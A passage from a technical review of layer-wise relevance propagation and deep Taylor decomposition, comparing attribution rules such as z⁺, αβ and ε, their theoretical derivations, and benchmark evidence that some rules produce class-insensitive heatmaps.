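Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy all three. The ε-rule does not have a low approximation error, because for ReLU networks it reduces to gradient × input as ε approaches zero and so uses only first-order terms. The αβ-rule and the z⁺-rule, which Deng and colleagues call "Deep Taylor", violate the ban on unrelated allocation. The z⁺-rule assigns nothing to inhibiting inputs, so it assigns any interaction effect among them to the exciting inputs.

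With non-negative inputs, this objection to the z⁺-rule requires a positive bias, which the 2015 theory excludes. For example, the neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 2) outputs 2 when all its inputs are zero. Setting either x₂ or x₃ to 2 reduces the output to zero, and setting both to 2 cannot lower it further. This overlap is an interaction effect of 2 between the two inhibiting inputs. If the bias is zero or negative, a ReLU neuron with non-negative inputs outputs zero whenever only inhibiting inputs are present. Relative to a baseline of zero, these inputs then have no effects among themselves for the z⁺-rule to misallocate. The objection does apply to the many image classifiers with positive biases.

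For neuron A and a baseline of zero, the first input alone produces an output of 3. Its interaction with the second input adds −1, its interaction with the third adds 1, and there are no other effects. If each participant receives between none and all of an interaction, the second input's share lies between −1 and 0 and the third's between 0 and 1. This excludes the shares (0, 3, 0), which most of the earlier conditions allow, but still permits the z-rule, the z⁺-rule and the Shapley values, (3, −0.5, 0.5). The principles do not determine how to divide an interaction among its participants. For an effect such as x₁²x₂x₃², integrated gradients gives x₁ two fifths, in proportion to its exponent, while the Shapley value gives it a third.

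The baseline, which serves as the root point, is also a free choice. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) included a principle about it in an earlier version of the framework, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*. They argued that a baseline is biased if some input features differ from it much more than others do, as when a black reference image favours white pixels. An unbiased baseline would differ from the input by about the same amount in every feature.

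This principle would determine the root for a single neuron. Lowering all of neuron A's inputs by 1.5 gives the root (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and the shares (3, −1.5, 1.5). But the root has negative coordinates, and if a neuron's weights add up to zero, lowering all its inputs equally never reaches a root. Deng and colleagues themselves noted that shifting every input by a constant usually doesn't change a model's output. The 2023 list of principles has no condition on the baseline.

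The verdict on the ε-rule also changed. In the 2020 paper it had a low approximation error but assigned the Taylor terms incorrectly, while in the 2023 paper it had a high error but assigned them correctly. The earlier analysis went layer by layer, and the later one treats the network as a single function. A fair split of Taylor terms depends on which function is expanded, and a layered network has more than one candidate. The 2020 paper also notes that the ε-rule is theoretically equivalent to gradient × input, yet it rates the approximation error of the ε-rule as low and that of gradient × input as high. The expansions need derivatives of every order, which ReLU networks lack, so both papers reason about smooth substitutes.

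### A reference flow in place of a root

The most recent proposal does not use root points. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) derive the z-rule, the z⁺-rule and the αβ-rule as solutions of one optimisation problem. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections that must be conserved at every neuron. Many flows meet this condition, so they select the one whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of a reference flow taken from the forward pass. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which is zero when the proportions are the same.

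The problem has a unique solution, which copies the reference's proportions at each neuron and scales them to the relevance that neuron receives. The minimum is therefore always zero. This solution is LRP's generic propagation rule, with the reference flow ρᵢⱼ from neuron i to neuron j in place of the contribution qᵢⱼ. If the reference has negative entries, Gibaru and Nyiri add a condition on the signs of the flow.

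Counting the bias as an extra input gives neuron A contributions of 4, −1 and 1 from the inputs and −1 from the bias. Using these as the reference gives the form of the z-rule that equals gradient × input, and using only the positive ones gives the z⁺-rule. A reference that weights the positive and negative contributions separately gives α2β1, which assigns 4.8, −1.5 and 1.2 to the inputs and −1.5 to the bias. Deep Taylor decomposition had no general derivation of α2β1, but in this framework it is as well founded as the other rules.

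The derivation also avoids the earlier disputes about expansions, since it needs neither a linear region nor a factor that stays constant. It covers networks whose output jumps, such as those that route each input to one of several expert subnetworks. It also shows a gap in the αβ-rule, because α2β1 passes on twice the neuron's relevance when a neuron has no inhibiting contributions. In that case, Gibaru and Nyiri's version uses the z⁺-rule, which restores conservation.

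But choosing a reference flow leaves as much freedom as choosing a root. Gibaru and Nyiri's theorem holds for any reference whose entries at each neuron have a nonzero sum, and they state that it "does not select a canonical reference". With the reference (0, 1, 0), the optimal shares for neuron A are (0, 3, 0). If no weight is zero, a reference ρ corresponds to the search direction vᵢ = ρᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ, so one can translate between the two frameworks. The freedom is greater in one respect, because the reference (0, 0, 1) produces the shares (0, 0, 3), which the non-negative domain had excluded.

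The resulting rule also depends on how closeness to the reference is measured. Comparing the flows connection by connection, instead of comparing the proportions at each neuron, yields a new rule called Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. This version needs the optimisation because copying the reference usually breaks conservation. Suppose an input feeds two hidden neurons with a reference flow of 1 each, and these send 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The z⁺-rule uses only the last step and sends 4 units through the first hidden neuron. The Sinkhorn rule balances both steps and sends 3.33. Making that neuron nine times as active and dividing its outgoing weight by nine leaves the network's function unchanged, but the Sinkhorn rule then sends 4.29 units through it, while the z⁺-rule still sends 4.

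Each proportional rule attains the minimum of zero for its own reference, so the objective cannot rank them. Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules by experiment. On 200 photographs, they blurred patches in order of relevance and recorded how VGG-16's output changed. Their perturbation score is higher if the output falls quickly when they blur the most relevant patches first and slowly when they blur them last. They also measured how much of the relevance lay on the animal in 200 photographs of cats and dogs.

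| Rule on VGG-16 | Output left with biases | Negative relevance | Perturbation score | Relevance on the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z (here gradient × input) | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 74% |
| z⁺ | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 82% |
| α2β1 with fallback | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 86% |
| Activity-weighted | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 79% |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 64% |
| Random map | – | – | −0.001 | 58% |

All these rules conserved the output almost perfectly once the biases' share was included, but their perturbation scores differed by up to a factor of eight. The z⁺-rule and α2β1 tied, so the test does not support the positivity requirement that distinguishes them. The Sinkhorn rule, the only one in the table based on a non-trivial optimisation, scored worse than both and took 22 seconds per image instead of a fraction of a second. A variant that counts inhibiting contributions as counter-evidence scored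 almost as well as those two but took 93 seconds per image.

The new activity-weighted rule is an αβ-rule in which each neuron's α is its activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. The more active a neuron is, the larger the share of its relevance it passes to the inputs that excite it. The rest, which is most of the relevance for a weakly active neuron, goes to the inputs that inhibit it, still with a positive sign.

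Gibaru and Nyiri also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden activations can be negative. On this network, the z⁺-rule lost a median of 45 per cent of the output because it had nothing to distribute to where all the contributions to a sum were negative. With the fallback, it conserved the output and scored 0.216. The activity-weighted rule scored highest, at 0.249. When the researchers blurred all but the most relevant tenth of the pixels, the network still recognised 47 per cent of the photographs with the activity-weighted rule and 41 per cent with the z⁺-rule and fallback. Measuring each activation from the lowest value in its layer, instead of from zero, raised the activity-weighted rule's result from 47 to 53 per cent. Both versions of the activity-weighted rule solve the optimisation problem exactly, each for its own reference.

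## Do the derived rules show what the network uses?

A propagation rule can give accurate maps whether or not its derivation is sound. Bach and colleagues published the z⁺-rule (as α1β0) before anyone had linked it to a Taylor expansion, and Gibaru and Nyiri later derived it without root points. Good test results therefore support the rule, but not the Taylor derivation in particular. Failures can be more informative, because if a rule fails in a way that its derivation gave no reason to expect, the derivation has left out something that matters.

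### The 2015 comparison with LRP

In the 2015 supplement, Montavon and colleagues conceded that the older LRP rules gave sharper maps than their own. The older rules also produced less of an artefact from the first convolutional layer, whose filters move across the image several pixels at a time (four in CaffeNet, two in GoogLeNet). But depending on the settings, the older rules assigned some relevance to the distractor digit or negative relevance to the black background.

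Nobody knew which pixels the networks had used, and a sharp map could simply trace the edges in the image. On the two-layer digit network, LRP also applied the same rule in both layers, whereas deep Taylor decomposition used two different rules and a trained relevance model. Either difference could have made its maps blurrier. The theory neither predicted the blurrier maps nor explained them afterwards, but this is only weak evidence against the derivation.

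### How repeated z⁺ steps lose the class

More seriously, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that in deep networks, maps from the z⁺-rule hardly depend on the class being explained.

The reason lies in the arithmetic of the backward pass. One can write the z⁺-rule for a layer as a matrix Z, in which each column lists how one upper neuron splits its relevance among the lower ones. Every entry is zero or positive, and without positive biases each column adds up to one. The relevance map is the product of these matrices, applied to a vector r that contains the output for the explained class and zeros for all the others:

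R = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · r

Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first upper neuron passes 80 per cent of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 20 per cent to the second, while the second upper neuron passes 40 and 60 per cent. To explain class A, one starts with one unit of relevance at the first neuron, and to explain class B, one starts with one unit at the second. The first neuron of each lower layer then receives the following shares:

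| Layers passed | Explaining class A | Explaining class B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.560 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.6667 | 0.6666 | 0.0001 |

Each layer mixes the two starting points a little more, and after ten layers they give practically the same map. The product of the matrices approaches rank one, meaning that all its columns point in the same direction. A rank-one matrix turns any relevance vector into the same map apart from overall scale, and normalising the map for display removes the scale.

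Sixt and colleagues prove this for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, if the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. They picture the columns of the first matrix as the edges of a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix only forms positive mixtures of these columns, so the result stays inside the cone, and the cone narrows with every step. This need not happen if some entries are negative. For example, if each layer's matrix has columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the difference between the two classes grows from 2 after one layer to 4 after two.

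Sixt and colleagues measured how close real networks come to the limit for infinitely many layers. They replaced the relevance in an upper layer with random numbers, propagated it downwards, and repeated this with other random numbers. They then compared the two results by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they differ only in scale. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, nearly all the modified backpropagation methods they tested reached at least 0.99. Even in a network with only six layers, the median for α1β0 was above 0.999999.

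Two further tests used real outputs on 200 ImageNet photographs. In the first, the methods that converge in this way gave almost the same map for a randomly chosen class as for the correct one. For one photograph, the α1β0 maps from VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly the same. In the second test, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, working down from the top of the network into the convolutional layers, and the maps from these methods again changed little.

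The problem also affects some rules that allow negative relevance. The common setting α2β1 also converged. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, so learning the root from data did not prevent convergence. The z-rule did not converge, because in these networks it amounts to gradient × input.

Using different rules in different layers helps in some networks. With the z-rule in the fully connected layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutional ones, VGG-16's maps changed when the weights in the top layers were randomized. But the upper layers could only make coarse regions brighter or dimmer, and the detail within each region stayed the same. Sixt and Landgraf give the example of a final convolutional layer with 8 × 8 locations, which would give 64 such regions. The combination did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layers mix information from most of the image.

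### Did the Taylor derivation predict this?

The 2015 conditions are almost enough to predict the convergence. Conservation makes the columns of each layer's matrix add up to one, and positivity rules out negative entries. Multiplying the matrices together could have shown the result in advance, but the derivation considers one neuron at a time and doesn't address what happens over many layers.

Montavon and colleagues wrote that abstractions formed in the top layers were necessary to hold the low-level parts of a heatmap together, and their relevance model includes a top-down term to carry this context. The local expansion treats that term as a constant and is equally exact whatever its value, so its exactness doesn't show whether the term has the same pattern for every class.

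The dilution argument for treating the term as nearly constant relies on similar averaging, which also reduces the differences between classes over many layers.

Converging maps can still be accurate. In a network with only non-negative weights and no biases, the z⁺-rule is identical to gradient × input, so if its maps for two classes converge, the two outputs do respond to the inputs in nearly the same proportions. The maps become misleading when the network distinguishes the classes by inhibition, which the rule leaves out. The positivity condition assumes that the model has no contradictory evidence, but a classifier that must choose between a cat and a dog probably treats some features of one as evidence against the other.

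The same research group did notice that relevance could lose its connection to the predicted concept. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the group's 2017 tutorial advised using fewer fully connected layers to prevent this. That advice is sensible, but it changes the network's design rather than the rule. Sixt and Landgraf trace the problem to the choice of root, since the non-negative matrices come from particular roots that the theory permits but does not require.

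### The right object, whatever the answer

The main evidence for the derived rules comes from a test in which the researchers knew where the relevant object was. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated pictures of three to ten coloured blocks, spheres and cylinders, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The network has to find the object described, so a good relevance map should highlight that object and not its neighbours. The final benchmark had 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones.

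They trained a relation network, an architecture designed for questions about several objects, which answered 93.3 per cent of the original test questions correctly. For each map they computed two scores. Mass accuracy is the fraction of all relevance that falls on the target object. For rank accuracy, one takes as many of the most relevant pixels as the object contains and counts the fraction that lie on it. The averages for correctly answered simple questions were:

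| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| α1β0, with the zᴮ-rule for pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| α1β0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The best LRP configuration was the one that deep Taylor decomposition recommends. Applying the ε-rule in the last three layers gave the same or slightly worse results, and applying it in every layer gave very poor results. Comparing the first two rows comes close to testing the zᴮ-rule on its own, and that rule did come from the theory. It helped a little here, although rank accuracy was slightly lower with it (0.74 against 0.76) when the researchers counted all the objects in the picture as correct.

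Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of each method on the same simple questions for which they reported scores. This favours methods with many variants, but the ranking largely held on the complex questions, where they kept the settings fixed. Integrated gradients depended heavily on the choice of reference point, and both of its scores fell to 0.27 with a black reference image.

The network's biases were unconstrained, so it did not meet the conditions of the 2015 derivation. Arras and colleagues suggested training a network that met them to see whether the maps would improve. Without that comparison, the scores support the rules but do not show that the theory's conditions matter.

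They also took their results as a reply to Sixt and colleagues. Relevance fell on the object in question, and more so when the network was confident, so the maps seemed closely tied to the prediction. They suggested that convergence might become a problem only in networks with very many layers, whereas theirs had 12.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment in 2022 with their own relation network, which was 93.47 per cent accurate. They computed three α1β0 maps for each of 1,000 cases: one for the correct answer, one for an incorrect answer of the same kind (such as "sphere" instead of "cube"), and one for the correct answer to a different question about the same picture. They scaled each map to the range 0 to 1 and compared the maps pixel by pixel.

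Most pixels changed little in either comparison. But changing the question visibly moved the highlighted region and produced about ten times as many pixels with a difference close to 1. Explaining a different answer to the same question left the map looking the same.

They explain this by how the network combines the picture with the question. The convolutional layers turn the picture into an 8 × 8 grid of locations. The network then forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of locations and attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair before further processing. Because the network learns to represent pictures and questions together, locations that match the question produce stronger activations. The z⁺-rule follows those activations, so the question affects the map through the forward pass, regardless of which answer one explains. Sixt and Landgraf call this information leakage.

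Suppose one neuron responds to a cyan sphere and another to a red cube, and both have equal positive weights to every answer. If a question about the sphere gives them activations of 5 and 1, the z⁺-rule assigns five sixths of the relevance to the sphere neuron, whether the answer is "metal" or "rubber". A question about the cube could reverse the activations, and the cube neuron would then receive five sixths.

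Both sets of findings can therefore be correct. Arras and colleagues always explained the answer the network gave, and the region they counted as correct depended only on the question. A map could score perfectly on such a test without containing any information about the answer. The formula for gradient × input depends on the chosen answer, but its mass accuracy was half that of the best LRP configuration.

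The second experiment is also limited. If the question asks for the shape of one object, the evidence for "sphere" and for "cube" should lie on that object, so even a perfect map might highlight the same region for both answers. The maps should still differ within that region, for example at the edges that rule out a sphere. Explaining an answer that depended on another object would have been a stricter test. Sixt and Landgraf also infer that retraining the final layers for a new task would not change the map, but in this experiment they changed only the answer they explained.

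*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information that a network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input. This interpretation fits the CLEVR results, since both answers could draw on the same information. But it gives up much of what deep Taylor decomposition was meant to provide, because relevance was supposed to be each input's share of one particular output.

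Tests on photographs with one main object can easily miss the problem. In Gibaru and Nyiri's 2026 blurring test on VGG-16, the z⁺-rule scored much better than gradient × input, but a map that highlights the object would score well even if it were the same for every class.

### Tests with known answers

A map that does not depend on the class is easier to detect when one picture contains several objects. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses 2 × 2 grids of photographs, each classified by the network with at least 99 per cent confidence. In the basic version, the four photographs belong to different classes, and the score is the fraction of positive relevance that falls on the photograph whose class is being explained. If a map were the same for all four classes, its four scores would add up to 1 and average 0.25, the same as if relevance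 were spread evenly over the grid.

This version has a weakness, because parts of one photograph can be real evidence for the class of another. Two breeds of dog, for example, share many features. A stricter version processes each photograph separately, with its own classifier, so any relevance on the other three photographs is certainly wrong. An intermediate version leaves some connections in place. The researchers computed 2,000 maps per method for each version, using VGG19 and ResNet152.

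They found that LRP could outperform all other methods, but only with carefully chosen rules and settings. The results also depended on the architecture and on how one writes the network down. The 2015 paper had described its method as stable across architectures and free of tuning. The grid results cover the whole LRP family, so they do not directly refute that description, but they are a reason to recheck a rule on each new network.

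However, the strict version cannot detect when a map stops depending on the class. Cutting the connections between photographs creates columns at right angles to each other, the case that Sixt and colleagues excluded from their theorem. The z⁺-rule then keeps relevance on the correct photograph, even if its map there would be the same for any class. The strict version can still detect relevance that reaches disconnected photographs, as happened with the pairs of cancelling neurons.

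These results date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly concern convolutional networks. Geoscientists have since taken up the question for regression, where a network predicts a quantity such as temperature instead of a class. They started from a 2022 synthetic benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues, which included deep Taylor decomposition. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the quantity to predict in this benchmark as a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so the researchers know each input's true contribution.

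Some true contributions in such a sum can be negative, and no map that is both conservative and positive can reproduce them. If one input contributes 3 and another −1, the output is 2. Such a map must divide 2 into non-negative shares, so it will get the size of the first contribution and the sign of the second wrong. Higgs and colleagues likewise object that α1β0 removes the distinction between supporting and opposing evidence, which often has a physical meaning in regression. Unlike the loss of the class, this failure follows directly from the stated conditions. It is a stronger objection to using the rule for such problems than to the derivation.

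Higgs and colleagues ran their own test on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from 1963 that are a standard example of chaos in weather science. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers, which predicted the system's three variables a short time ahead almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). Because the equations are known, they could calculate how each variable affects the forecast without using the network. They calculated three sets of reference values, one for each family of explanation methods. The reference for LRP and gradient × input was the true derivative multiplied by the current state.

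At 500 points, they compared the effect of each of the three inputs on each of the three outputs, which gave 4,500 values per method. The ε-rule and the γ-rule had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input. For α1β0 the correlation was only 0.68, or 0.50 when they ignored signs. They had applied α1β0 only in the next-to-last layer and used the ε-rule everywhere else, so changing the rule in one layer was enough to change the explanation substantially. α1β0 was also the only method in its family whose relevance sizes had a correlation below 0.86 with the physical reference.

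The reference uses the same formula as gradient × input, so it favours rules that behave like the gradient. Higgs and colleagues therefore treat each reference as the truth only for the family it was built to match. The physics may also differ from what the network has learned. The explanations differed most from the physical references in regions where the forecasts were best, so a faithful map of the network could still score low there. This mismatch does not explain why α1β0 differs so much from the other rules, since all of them explained the same network.

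The rule was again applied outside the conditions of its derivation, which assumes that the output is never negative. The Lorenz variables take both signs. Higgs and colleagues still consider rules that favour positive contributions useful for some purposes, such as finding out what drives a heatwave or heavy rainfall.
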